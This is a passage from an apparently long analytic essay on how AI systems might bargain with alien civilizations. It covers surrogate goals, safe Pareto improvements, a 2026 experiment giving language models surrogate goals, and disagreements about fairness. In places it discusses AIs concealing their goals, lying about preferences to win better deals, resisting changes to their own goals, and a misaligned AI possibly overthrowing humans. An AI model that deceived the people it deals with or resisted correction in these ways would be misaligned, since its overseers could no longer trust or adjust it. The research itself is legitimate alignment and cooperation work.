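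The AI's makers would be most tempted to break the equal response condition. They lose nothing if the alien destroys the monument, so they would like the AI to refuse every demand backed by that threat. But an alien that foresaw this would expect to lose 5 units by threatening the monument, so it would threaten the real thing instead. It would do the same if the AI yielded to 50 percent of threats against the real thing and 47 percent of threats against the monument, because it would expect 7.5 units from the former and only 6.75 from the latter.

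The AI could instead yield more often when the alien threatens the monument. The alien would gladly switch to that target, but extortion would become more profitable, so the AI would face more of it. Baumann therefore wants a surrogate goal to be as close as possible to "threatener-neutral", leaving threats exactly as attractive as before. If the change made threats less attractive, threateners might punish the AI for adopting it. The punishment would have to harm the original goal, since that is all the AI cares about while deciding whether to change.

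Credibility matters because the alien acts on what it believes about the AI's goals. If the alien thinks the AI's concern for the monument is a bluff, it will instead threaten what the AI originally cared about.

Even if all three conditions hold, the AI loses resources whenever it gives in. Baumann recommends combining surrogate goals with other defences. The best simple policy in the last section was to yield just under one time in five, which deters any alien that responds to incentives but loses about 52 units on average to one that threatens regardless. If that alien threatened the monument instead, the average loss would be about 4. Whether it would switch to the monument depends on why it wasn't deterred. An alien that had misjudged how often the AI gives in would still prefer whichever threat took fewer resources, but one acting out of habit or rage might not.

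### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, however the original bargaining would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gave the first formal account of the idea. It considers parties who leave their decisions to representatives, as the makers of an AI do. The parties trust their representatives to play well but cannot predict their choices or even assign probabilities to them.

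In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, want the same empty desert for the oil under it. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. A country with an army can invade one without, which is worth 5 to the invader and −5 to the victim. Each commission is therefore better off raising an army whatever the other side does, and only has to decide whether to demand the desert. The table gives the payoffs to Aliceland and Bobbesia, in that order.

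| What the commissions decide | Both countries armed | Both countries unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The only difference is in the top row. When both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war if both are armed, but only have a dispute if both are unarmed.

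Each country could tell its commission to stay unarmed, but to dislike a clash of demands as much as it would have disliked the war, at −3. Each gives this instruction only if the other country does too. The commissions then face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same decisions. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute, and in every other case the outcome is unchanged.

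Let Γ be the original game and Γ* the game that the parties tell their representatives to play instead. Let Π(Γ) be the outcome that the representatives reach in Γ, and let u give the original parties' own payoffs. Then Γ* is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if it is certain that u(Π(Γ*)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every party. In the only symmetric equilibrium of the armed game, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the countries would be right to make it even if they had no idea how likely war was.

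The proof makes two assumptions about the representatives. The first, which is standard in game theory, is that they never choose an option that is worse than some other option whatever the other side does, and that removing such options from the game does not affect what they choose. The second, which seems less safe, is that they play games with the same structure in the same way. People often settle on an outcome because of how its options are labelled, and an alien might treat a threat against a monument differently from a threat against a populated star system, even if the payoffs were identical. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that labels can matter and suggest treating such context as information outside the game, but they do not model it.

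A country might also cheat by telling its commission to raise an army. To prevent this, each country could write its instruction as a program that reads the other side's program. If the two programs are analogous, it plays the safer game. Otherwise, it raises an army and demands the desert. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that parties can reach any safe Pareto improvement this way, as a Nash equilibrium between their programs, if the original game already gave each party at least what it could guarantee itself.

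Some improvements need only one side to change its instructions. In another example, two robots share a resource and must choose between two projects. One has an incentive to steal the resource, so the other guards it, which slows both down. If the first robot's owner reliably forbids theft, and adjusts how the robot values the projects so that its choice between them stays the same, both owners gain at least one unit whatever the robots choose. Surrogate goals also require only one side to change. An alien would only have to notice that it could make its threat in a different form, and would not have to alter its own goals or sign anything.

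### What changes when agents have beliefs about each other

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the parties cannot put probabilities on what their representatives will do. An advanced AI probably could, and it might then turn down a safe Pareto improvement for fear of losing bargaining power. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) covers this case. Each agent chooses a program that can read the other program's code, and bases its choice on what it expects to do best given its own beliefs about the other side, which may be wrong.

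Their example is a meeting with three possible times. The first agent's preferred time gives it 3 and the second agent 1. The second agent's preferred time gives it 3 and the first agent 1. A third time, which neither likes much, gives each of them 1. If the agents do not agree on a time, they do not meet and both get 0. This can happen if each agent insists on its preferred time because it expects the other to back down.

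A *renegotiation program* contains the program that the agent would otherwise have used, and first computes what would happen if both sides used their original programs. If the result would be wasteful, it proposes something better for both, such as the third time slot. If the other program proposes the same thing, they do it. Otherwise both sides use their original programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that an agent never expects to do worse by using a renegotiation program if it is certain that nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that any program that does not renegotiate with it will treat it as it would have treated the original program.

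There may still be many possible improvements, and each agent may prefer a different one, a problem Oesterheld and Conitzer had also noticed. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on the other program, so the two sides don't have to name exactly the same outcome. If we also assume that nobody punishes an agent for adding certain fallback outcomes to its set, each agent can secure at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes that waste nothing. In the meeting example, that payoff is 1.

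Neither side ends up worse off than if it had given the other everything it demanded. Each agent offers only fallbacks that are no better for the other side than giving in completely would have been, so the other side gains nothing by provoking a conflict to reach them. This guarantee is rather low. If two civilizations were about to fight over 100 galaxies, the AI from Earth could still end up with none of them, though it would avoid the war. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the agents cannot guarantee more in general.

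The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several weaknesses of this result in its 2026 research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The proof assumes that the agents choose their programs independently and can check exactly how each other's programs would have responded to other programs. The published algorithm also offers its fallback too freely, which could encourage the other side to bargain harder. The Center thinks this is easy to fix but has not confirmed it.

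### Why the parties need not agree on what is fair

In the last section's dispute over 100 galaxies, the AI insisted on at least 50 and the alien on at least 67, because they used different definitions of fairness. With a safe Pareto improvement, both would keep the same demands, and only the consequences of failing to agree would change. It would not settle which of them was right. A party that adopts one therefore neither lowers its demands, which would make it easier to exploit, nor raises them, which would make conflict more likely.

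*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) contrasts surrogate goals with paying a potential threatener a fixed sum to leave you alone. To set the right price, you would have to estimate how much the threatener would otherwise extract from you. With a surrogate goal, you do not need to know whether the other side is likely to make a threat, or whether you would be wise to give in. You only need to ensure that your AI responds to the surrogate threat as it would to the real one.

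This is more useful between strangers than between rivals on Earth, who can often use law, custom or past deals to judge what would be fair or who would win a fight. Civilizations that have just met have none of these, and the previous section's rule for accepting unfair offers by lottery works only if the AI has an idea of what is fair and knows the alien's payoffs.

The AI still needs to know something about the alien. If the alien threatens to destroy the monument unless the AI meets its demands, the AI has to decide how it would have responded to a real threat, which depends on how much harm the alien could have done. The alien has a reason to exaggerate that harm. But the AI would face the same difficulty if the alien threatened it directly, so the surrogate goal does not make the AI's task much harder.

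Other safe Pareto improvements need more information. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes *simulated conflict*, in which the parties bargain as usual but, if talks fail, simulate the war and honour the result. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention a simpler version, a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. This could prevent wars over territory, which a surrogate goal does not address. But both sides would have to trust the estimate of their military strength, and each would have a reason to hide its weaknesses and claim weapons it did not have. Two civilizations that had never fought anyone might find such an estimate very hard to trust.

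### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld and colleagues reported the first experiment in giving a surrogate goal to a real AI. They used three language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old.

The surrogate goal was to prevent threateners from burning their own money. The experimenters wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its online directory. The company threatens to spend a sum of money on spreading damaging rumours about him in the ordinary version, and to burn the same sum in the surrogate version. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

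The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. In early trials, some models never gave in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. The experimenters therefore wrote instructions explaining which kinds of threats to take seriously, and sampled 20 answers to each scenario to estimate how often a model would give in.

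They compared four methods:

- In *prompting*, they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- In *fine-tuning*, they trained GPT-3.5 further on examples, so that it learned to answer surrogate threats as it had answered ordinary ones. They trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- In *three-step scaffolding*, a program called the model up to three times. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote it as the corresponding ordinary threat. It then answered the rewritten version without seeing the original.
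- In the last method, they used the same three steps but fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to do the rewriting.

Because the steps are separate, the model makes its decision without information about the surrogate goal. If it had information that the threat was harmless to its user, it might be less likely to give in. The AI's makers would face the same temptation to refuse at the border. If the model detects and rewrites the threat correctly, it must respond as it would have to the ordinary threat.

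To measure how well each method worked, Oesterheld and colleagues squared the difference between the two rates of giving in for each scenario and averaged the results. On this scale, a true score of 0.001 would mean a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning came closest to making the two rates equal, three-step scaffolding was a close second, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across models. The evidence is incomplete because GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite the threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers from it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

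The methods also differed in their side effects. Fine-tuning and the three-step method barely changed the responses to ordinary threats, but prompting changed them more. To test whether the models would give more weight to burned money in general, the experimenters wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which somebody could prevent money from burning but nobody was making a threat. With the three-step method, the models' choices shifted by at most 1 to 5 percent, depending on the model. The shift was about 9 percent with fine-tuning. With prompting, it was a little over 5 percent if the model could reason before answering and more than 10 percent if it could not.

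Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard ability tests, mostly because it refused to answer more often. GPT-4's scores did not fall, and the other methods had little or no effect on test scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it reproduces the intended behaviour almost as well as fine-tuning, with fewer side effects.

The scenarios were simple: every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart, and victims could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, a victim might also build defences or call in a third party, and then it is less clear what responding to both threats in the same way would mean. The experiment also tested only the victims, not whether a threatener would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. An alien's choice between the two kinds of threat is harder to predict than the victim's response.

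### Would an alien believe it?

An alien has to understand that the AI will respond as if the monument mattered, but it does not have to share the AI's concern for it. Humans have arrived at similar ideas without any theory. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, and counting coup, in which Native American warriors of the Great Plains won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. This suggests that the idea is not very hard to find, though all the examples come from one species. Burning one's own resources might be easier to explain to an alien than the significance of a platinum sphere.

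Convincing the alien that the AI cares about the monument is harder than explaining the surrogate goal to it. An AI that only pretended to care would benefit even more than one that really did, because the alien would threaten the monument and the AI would always refuse its demands. So the alien has good reason to distrust an AI that invites it to threaten something worthless.

Suppose the alien believes with probability r that the AI's concern is real, and expects a pretender to refuse every time. If destroying the monument is as bad for the alien as carrying out the real threat, the alien will switch only if it is certain the concern is real. If destroying the monument is half as bad, r must be at least about 89 percent. Even if destroying it did the alien no harm, r would have to be at least 75 percent.

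Baumann hoped that advanced AIs could solve this problem by running faithful simulations of each other. DiGiovanni lists tools for interpreting AIs' inner workings among the capabilities that might let others verify their commitments. But an alien meeting the AI as a stranger would have to be sure that it was simulating that AI and not a decoy. A system with separate steps for detecting and rewriting threats might be easier to inspect than a goal spread throughout a neural network, but the alien would still have to confirm that the AI used that system.

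There may be ways to avoid inspecting code. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements that depend only on promises whose breach would show in a party's behavior. One example is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. An alien could check from a distance whether the AI had used a forbidden weapon. A surrogate goal would be harder to check, because the promise concerns how often the AI would give in, and the AI might refuse once whether it cared about the surrogate goal or only pretended to.

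An AI that already has a surrogate goal would rather keep it secret, because it now dislikes losing the monument and telling an alien about it would invite threats. An AI that has not yet adopted the goal has good reason to announce it, so Baumann thinks it is easier to broadcast the change before making it. He also suggests giving an AI the goal from the start, but that AI would have a reason to hide the goal when it met aliens. Its makers would need to bind it to disclose the goal, or have it adopt the goal only after contact.

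If the alien does not believe in the surrogate goal, it will threaten the original one, and the AI will respond as it would have without the surrogate, so it is no worse off. This is an advantage over a policy of refusal, under which an alien that wrongly expects the AI to yield may carry out a threat that does terrible damage. The advantage disappears if the makers try to push threats towards the monument by having the AI resist threats to the original goal more firmly. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this option but note that it would change how the AI treats a threatener that ignores the surrogate goal.

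### Would it bother to switch?

Even an alien that is sure of the AI's goals gains nothing by switching to the surrogate threat if the two threats are equally good for it. The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes making the alien lose slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat. If the alien lost 4.9 units instead of 5 by destroying the monument, it would expect to gain 7.55 units instead of 7.5. A larger reduction could make up for the risk that the surrogate goal is fake.

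The discount must be small, because it makes extortion more profitable. If destroying the monument took only 2.5 units, threats would be profitable once the AI yielded more than 11 percent of the time, instead of 20 percent. Some aliens that would have left the AI alone would then threaten it.

Setting the right discount is difficult when the AI doesn't know how much the alien would spend to carry out the real threat. Baumann raised this problem in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (2018), and in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) he began to model threateners who privately know how much they would lose by carrying out each kind of threat, including through damage to their reputation and the reaction of third parties. Suppose that some aliens would spend 5 units on the real threat and others only 2. If destroying the monument takes 5 units, the aliens who would spend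 2 will keep making the real threat. If it takes just under 2, both kinds will switch, but those who would have spent 5 will expect to gain about 9 units from each threat instead of 7.5. An AI that knew nothing about alien weapons would have to accept one of these problems or some of both.

An alien might also threaten both the monument and something the AI really values, to put as much pressure on it as possible. Baumann suggests giving the surrogate goal no upper limit. The AI could dislike a bigger sphere more than a smaller one, or the loss of ten monuments more than the loss of one, so that an alien could make a bigger threat without targeting anything of real value. It also helps if the surrogate goal is unrelated to the AI's real goals. If the surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both that goal and Alice's life by threatening to kill her.

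None of this works on aliens that want to do harm for its own sake. Suppose an alien gets satisfaction worth 2 units from destroying things that humans value. Carrying out the real threat then leaves it only 3 units worse off, and it will not switch unless the monument would leave it at most 3 units worse off. If the satisfaction is worth more than 5 units, it will attack whether or not the AI gives in, so there is no threat to redirect. A surrogate goal is also useless if the alien destroys a star system only because it wants the material.

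### Keeping the goal for millions of years

An AI might carry a surrogate goal for hundreds of millions of years before it met anyone, and meanwhile the goal could distort its behaviour. An AI that valued its monument as much as 60 units of other things would want to protect it, perhaps by building a fortress around it. This would waste resources and defeat the monument's purpose by making it harder to destroy than the things it was supposed to protect. An AI that hated platinum spheres might try to collect all the platinum it could find, or to stop aliens who were making spheres for their own reasons.

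The distortions in the language-model experiment were small, but they occurred in single decisions. If an AI makes decisions for millions of years, even a 1 percent shift could accumulate into a large one.

One way to limit the damage is to give the AI a surrogate goal about something so specific that it almost never arises by accident, which is why Baumann's sphere has such an odd diameter. Baumann prefers a *dormant* surrogate goal, which an AI acquires only when somebody threatens it. Until then, the AI would have no reason to guard monuments or collect platinum, and its existing goals would give it no reason to remove the trigger. But the trigger has to distinguish threats from trade and hard bargaining, which is difficult when the parties have no shared baseline, as the last section showed.

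Once an AI cares about its surrogate goal, it might want to protect that goal by adopting another surrogate goal, or to delete it so that nobody can exploit it. Yudkowsky rejected surrogate goals for this reason. Baumann replies that the AI could also value keeping its present goals, though he admits that forbidding all changes might be a mistake if the AI later found a good reason to make one. He thinks updateless decision theory offers a neater solution. The AI would keep its original goals and treat threats against the monument as if they were real, because that policy best serves those goals.

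The AI's outposts would also have to agree on the surrogate goal. Baumann describes a family whose members each adopt a different one. Bob can use a surrogate goal to threaten only one member at a time, but a threat to kill Alice puts pressure on the whole family, so he may go back to threatening her. Similarly, if every outpost had its own monument, an alien might prefer to threaten something they all cared about, such as Earth. A shared goal would be easiest to arrange before the outposts separated.

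If the AI never meets anyone, a dormant goal should do little harm, and a surrogate goal could even limit the damage if a fault reversed the AI's goals and made it pursue whatever it had most wanted to prevent. An AI whose strongest aversion was to platinum spheres would then fill space with those instead of suffering. This protection would require an active goal, however, which would give the AI reasons to guard and hoard that a dormant goal avoids.

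### When agents would adopt surrogate goals

If surrogate goals benefit both sides, advanced AIs might invent and adopt them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this is probable but not overwhelmingly likely. An AI could make a crude commitment early on that prevented it from adopting them later. Its developers could also rule them out by accident. For example, they might strictly forbid the AI to change its values without human approval, and a war might then kill everyone who could give that approval.

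An agent might decline a safe Pareto improvement mainly because of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when the consequences are less severe. If both sides know that a failed negotiation will destroy a monument instead of a star system, each may demand more. The Center therefore expects an agent to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if this does not encourage the other side to raise its demands. It is considering two ways to make that condition precise. Under *participation independence*, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side takes part. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it demands the same amount as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part.

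An AI can satisfy participation independence and still violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose the AI from Earth would normally demand 50 percent of any disputed region, but demands 60 percent because it expects most advanced civilizations to use surrogate goals. It makes this demand of everyone, so it satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence because its expectation changed the demand. If it meets a civilization that does not use such methods, the higher demand makes a real war more likely. The Center has not yet worked out whether agents would insist on foreknowledge independence, the stricter condition.

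A policy that is better for everyone than the original may still not be the best one available. An AI that yields half the time loses 10 units on average if the alien threatens the monument. An AI known to refuse every threat loses 60q units on average, where q is the share of aliens that threaten regardless, so it does better without any surrogate goal if q is below one sixth. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements. Showing that a new policy improves on an old one doesn't explain why an agent should start from the old one. DiGiovanni and colleagues' renegotiation programs partly close this gap, because an agent can add renegotiation to any policy.

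The Center also thinks that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An AI that already cares about its monument has something to lose when it decides how firmly to resist threats, so it will choose about as carefully as if the threats were against its original goals. If it decides first, knowing that it will get a surrogate goal later, it has little reason to be careful. Baumann likewise advises adopting a surrogate goal before trying anything that threateners would dislike, such as a commitment never to give in, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate. Commitment races make this order harder to follow, since an agent in a hurry to commit may lock in its demands before it has thought about surrogate goals.

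## Openness to compromise

A surrogate goal limits the damage when bargaining fails, while openness to compromise should make failure less frequent. Openness to compromise can mean three things, and an AI could have any one of them without the others. Its goals may leave room for a deal because it could mostly achieve them with only part of the territory. It may be willing to accept a settlement that it considers less than fair. Or it may be willing to cooperate if the other side does too.

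### Dividing a hundred galaxies

To see how goals can leave room for a deal, suppose two equally strong civilizations both want a cluster of 100 galaxies. If they fight, each has an even chance of taking all of them, and the war destroys no resources and uses none up. The alien AI values x galaxies at x. The AI from Earth has diminishing returns and values them at √x, so its first galaxy is worth 1 and its hundredth adds only about 0.05.

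War is worth 50 galaxies to the alien on average, so it accepts any split that leaves it at least 50. To the AI from Earth, war is worth half of √100, which is 5. Getting 25 galaxies for certain is also worth 5, so the AI accepts anything above 25. Every split that gives the AI between 25 and 50 galaxies is therefore better than war for both sides.

If both sides valued galaxies as the alien does, each would demand at least 50, and a little overconfidence would be enough to start a war. Two civilizations that each put their chance of winning at 55 percent would both demand at least 55 galaxies. If the AI from Earth has diminishing returns, the same overconfidence only narrows the range of acceptable splits, to those that give it between about 30 and 45 galaxies. Some split remains acceptable until both sides put their chances of winning above about 62 percent.

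The Nash bargaining solution predicts that the two sides will settle at the point in the range that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Here, the AI's share x maximises (√x − 5)(50 − x), so the AI gets about 37 galaxies and the alien about 63. An AI that valued galaxies the way the alien does would get 50.

Goals like these are *resource-satiable*, meaning that modest resources mostly satisfy them and each additional galaxy adds less. They make peace easier, but an AI that has them ends up with less territory.

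### When the lost territory matters

Whether 13 galaxies are a serious loss depends on what the AI's makers value. If they have the same diminishing returns as their AI, 37 galaxies are worth about 14 percent less to them than 50, but still more than going to war. If they value every galaxy equally, they lose a quarter of what they could have had, and would have done better on average with the war that wasted no resources.

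Real wars destroy things, which changes the calculation. If a war would wreck half of the galaxies, the Nash solution gives the AI about 40 galaxies if it has diminishing returns and 50 if it does not, while war would leave it with 25 on average. Makers who value every galaxy equally should still want an AI with diminishing returns if it would always make peace and an AI without them would have more than a 40 percent chance of ending up at war.

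Territory may also make a civilization stronger. If a civilization's chance of winning its next war equalled its share of this cluster, the AI from Earth would get only about a quarter of the next hundred galaxies. A far-sighted AI would therefore bargain harder than its goals alone warrant. The alien would have a related problem, because a party that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, and its neighbour may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

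Wanting few resources does little to protect an AI from a much stronger civilization. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that bargaining guarantees each party only what it would get if talks failed, which can be less than it had before the parties met. If the AI from Earth had already settled the 100 galaxies, and an alien arrived with a 90% chance of winning a war, the Nash solution would leave the AI with about 5 galaxies. Both sides would prefer that to war, but the AI would have been better off if the alien had never come.

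In that situation, more depends on the appetite of the stronger side. Mohseni models humans and a far more capable AI that no longer needs them, but the result carries over to two civilizations. Let α be the weight that the stronger party puts on the weaker party's welfare, with 1 − α on its own goal. To leave the weaker party as well off as before they met, it needs

α ≥ κx / (κx + b),

where x is the share of resources that the weaker party requires, b is the welfare it gets from them, and κ is how much the stronger party could achieve with each unit of resources. If the stronger party could get nine times as much from that share as the weaker one does, α must be at least 0.9. As κ grows, α has to approach 1, so an insatiable neighbour would need to care about us almost exclusively. If the neighbour's goals are satiable, much less care is enough.

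There is some reason to hope that aliens are satiable. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) collects evidence that human well-being rises only with the logarithm of income, and that research and hard computations also bring diminishing returns. It argues that creatures with diminishing returns cooperate more readily, because they lose little by giving away or trading what they barely need. If a civilization valued x galaxies at the logarithm of 1 + x, it would accept anything above about 9 of the 100 galaxies rather than fight the costless war.

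But the aliens' AI may not share its makers' goals, and civilizations with satiable goals have less reason to spread across millions of galaxies, so those that reach a border with us may disproportionately be insatiable. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* argues for researching alien values now, because they largely determine whether a meeting leads to cooperation or conflict. A commenter replied that a future superintelligence will be better than we are at inferring those values. That seems right for deciding what to offer the aliens, which the AI can do late, but how satiable its own goals are is more likely to have been fixed early.

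An AI with satiable goals also has a motive to hide them. As Shlomi observes in a forum comment, any bargaining method that always reaches an efficient agreement is vulnerable to lying about preferences. If the AI from Earth convinced the alien that it valued galaxies linearly, it would get 50 instead of 37. The alien might also lie, claiming that it could not accept less than 60. The two could then go to war even though many splits would have suited both.

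### Traits for an AI that its makers failed to align

Lukas Finnveden, who writes about preparing for advanced AI, has asked which traits we should prefer in a misaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its makers intended. He looks for traits that would leave the humans, aliens or other misaligned AIs it meets better off by their own standards, without much disadvantage to the AI itself. One reason to care about the aliens is that some of them, perhaps a small fraction, may have values that overlap with ours. Even if an AI from Earth ignores everything we value, it could still do some good by dealing peacefully with such a civilization.

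The galaxy example shows why diminishing returns to resources are on the list. Increasing returns would be worst for compromise. If x galaxies were worth x² to the AI, it would prefer the costless war to any split that gave it fewer than 71, and the alien would never agree to give it that many. Finnveden adds that an AI with strongly diminishing returns might also have little motive to overthrow humans, if they had shown they would treat it well.

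He also wants the AI to have no spiteful preferences, meaning that it does not value frustrating others. Spite removes the main reason for peace, which is that war is destructive. Two sides that value galaxies linearly would each normally accept any share above 25 to avoid the war that wrecks half of the galaxies. If each counted a galaxy lost by the other side as equal to one gained, each would hold out for 50. With any more spite, no split would satisfy both. Finnveden allows that a mild desire for retribution might be acceptable, or even good, if it discouraged bad behaviour without escalating conflicts.

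His suggestion about decision theory is more doubtful. An AI that follows evidential decision theory may treat its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents far away are cooperating too, and so have a reason to be generous even to civilizations it can never reach. But evidential agents also give in to blackmail unless they commit beforehand not to, so the trait that makes an AI cooperative with honest aliens could let dishonest ones exploit it.

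The last trait on the list is *porous values*, an idea from Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). Like a sponge, a porous value extends through a large volume but leaves most of the space free for other uses. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants every region the size of the observable universe to contain at least one "cookie", which could be a particular one-megabyte data file. The AI cannot put files in all those places, but the AIs that live there could do so using almost none of their resources, so it would give them a lot in return.

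Bostrom meant this as a fallback in case nobody worked out how to give an AI good values. He had in mind acausal trade, in which the parties never communicate and each acts on its prediction of what the other will do. If the AI's main goal is U₁ and the porous value is U₂, which runs from 0 to 1, its overall goal (when U₁ is not negative) is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂) + εU₂.

Here γ is the weight of the porous value, and the tiny ε gives the AI some interest in cookies even if U₁ is zero. Suppose U₁ turns out to be the number of paperclips, the AI controls 100 billion galaxies, γ is 0.1, and U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie. Persuading 1 percent of them to make one raises U by 0.1 percent, so the AI would give up as many as 100 million galaxies to do so. (Bostrom gives the figure as a billion, ten times what the formula implies.) Even if the aliens captured only 1 percent of that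 surplus, only 1 percent of them were at all friendly to humans, and that friendliness had only 1 percent of the influence on their decisions, humans would still get 100 galaxies.

At a border, the AI could trade directly. Suppose both sides value galaxies linearly, but the AI from Earth also values a data file in the alien's home territory as much as 10 galaxies, and can get it only by agreement. The AI would now accept any split that gives it more than 40 galaxies, instead of 50, so a deal becomes possible, and the Nash solution gives it 45. However, the file is worthless to the AI's makers, who have lost 5 galaxies. The deal is good for them only if it prevents a destructive war, or if the AI is so badly misaligned that they do not care how many galaxies it has. The file takes few resources to keep, but the alien would also lose almost nothing by deleting it, and could threaten to do so.

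Porous values can also give others bad incentives. If the AI cares about the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie, each of them has a reason to copy itself many times to increase its influence. Bostrom suggests counting only AIs that originated independently, but then each has a reason to stop others from arising. The AI might also get its cookies without giving anything in return, if aliens were already making every plausible kind of cookie to trade with somebody else. He therefore proposes counting a cookie only if its maker built it specifically for this AI.

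Compromise is also easier when two civilizations want different things. *Stratified Utopia* argues that when parties value different kinds of resources, each kind is likely to go to whoever values it most, and that this is desirable. If the AI from Earth wanted stars with habitable planets and the alien wanted black holes, both could have nearly everything they wanted. Bostrom notes that a single object can even satisfy two people with different values, as when one wants things that walk like ducks and the other wants things that quack like them.

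### Sincere disagreement about what is fair

When a range of deals would be better than war, the parties still have to choose one, and they may disagree about which to choose even if each follows an impartial principle. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players must go to the same concert or get nothing. Bach gives the first player 4 and the second 1, and Stravinsky gives each of them 2. Someone who wants the largest total chooses Bach, and someone who wants to help whoever is worse off chooses Stravinsky. The Nash solution, which maximises the product of the players' average payoffs, is to toss a coin between the concerts, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5.

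The same happens with the 100 galaxies. In the table, the gains are those over the costless war.

| Standard of fairness | What it requires | Galaxies for the AI from Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | The largest product of the two gains | 37 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Each side gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain | 37 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains | 48 |
| Utilitarian | The largest total value that both sides will accept | 25 |

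The egalitarian answer depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If we wrote the AI's values as 10√x, so that all 100 galaxies were worth 100 to either side, equal gains would give it 38 galaxies instead. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions do not depend on the units, but they have other defects. Under the Nash solution, a party can lose when more becomes available to both. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, removing an option that nobody would have chosen can change the result. Each standard lacks some property that seems reasonable, so two intelligent and honest civilizations could adopt different standards.

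Even AI systems from one planet differ about how to share. In an April 2026 study listed in New Economics Papers' *nep-gth* (2026), a bulletin of research on game theory, ten language models divided money in the Ultimatum Game and in the Dictator Game, where the other player cannot refuse. Four models were consistently more generous than humans, two were consistently less generous, and four varied with the amount at stake. Only five offered more when the other player could refuse. If models trained on similar human writing differ this much, we should not assume that aliens will agree with us about how to share.

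Stastny and colleagues tested how AI agents with different standards interact. They trained simple learning agents in pairs and matched agents from separate training runs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, these newly matched agents typically cooperated. In lopsided bargaining games, newly matched agents that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and those with different standards did much worse. In one game, where the agents collected coins on a grid, some mistook a different standard for cheating and punished it.

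The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable standards instead of one. When an agent found its partner following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only what it recognised as cheating. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no standard in common. It improved even when only one agent was flexible.

Flexibility leaves an AI open to exploitation, because a stubborn partner gets its way. An AI from Earth that would accept any of the four standards in the table would get 25 galaxies when bargaining with an alien that would accept only the utilitarian one, whether the alien held that view sincerely or had chosen it to get a better deal. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between flexibility and exploitability as fundamental. Their agents knew each other's payoffs, but the AI and the alien would not.

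Yudkowsky's rule reduces what an AI loses by tolerating other ideas of fairness. Under this rule, the AI may accept a deal it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* suggests that each party list deals, starting with the one it considers fair and getting worse for both sides at every step. Suppose the AI from Earth thinks it should get 48 galaxies and the alien 52, while the alien thinks the split should be 37 and 63. They could agree on a deal that gives the AI a little under 37 and the alien a little under 52. About 11 galaxies would stay empty, but both sides would do better than by fighting. If the alien had claimed that only a split of 30 and 70 was fair, the AI would have received less, but the alien would still have had no more than 52.

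One commenter wanted to remove the penalty and simply give each side what the other considers fair for it. Another replied that the alien would then gain nothing by being generous to the AI, so that even slight spite could lead it to assign the AI almost nothing. A small penalty gives it a reason not to. The penalty must also take account of the alien's other opportunities. An alien that gets a reduced deal at one outpost loses nothing if it can make up the difference at the next. (Accepting unfair offers by lottery, as described earlier, follows the same principle.)

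### A promise to share the universe

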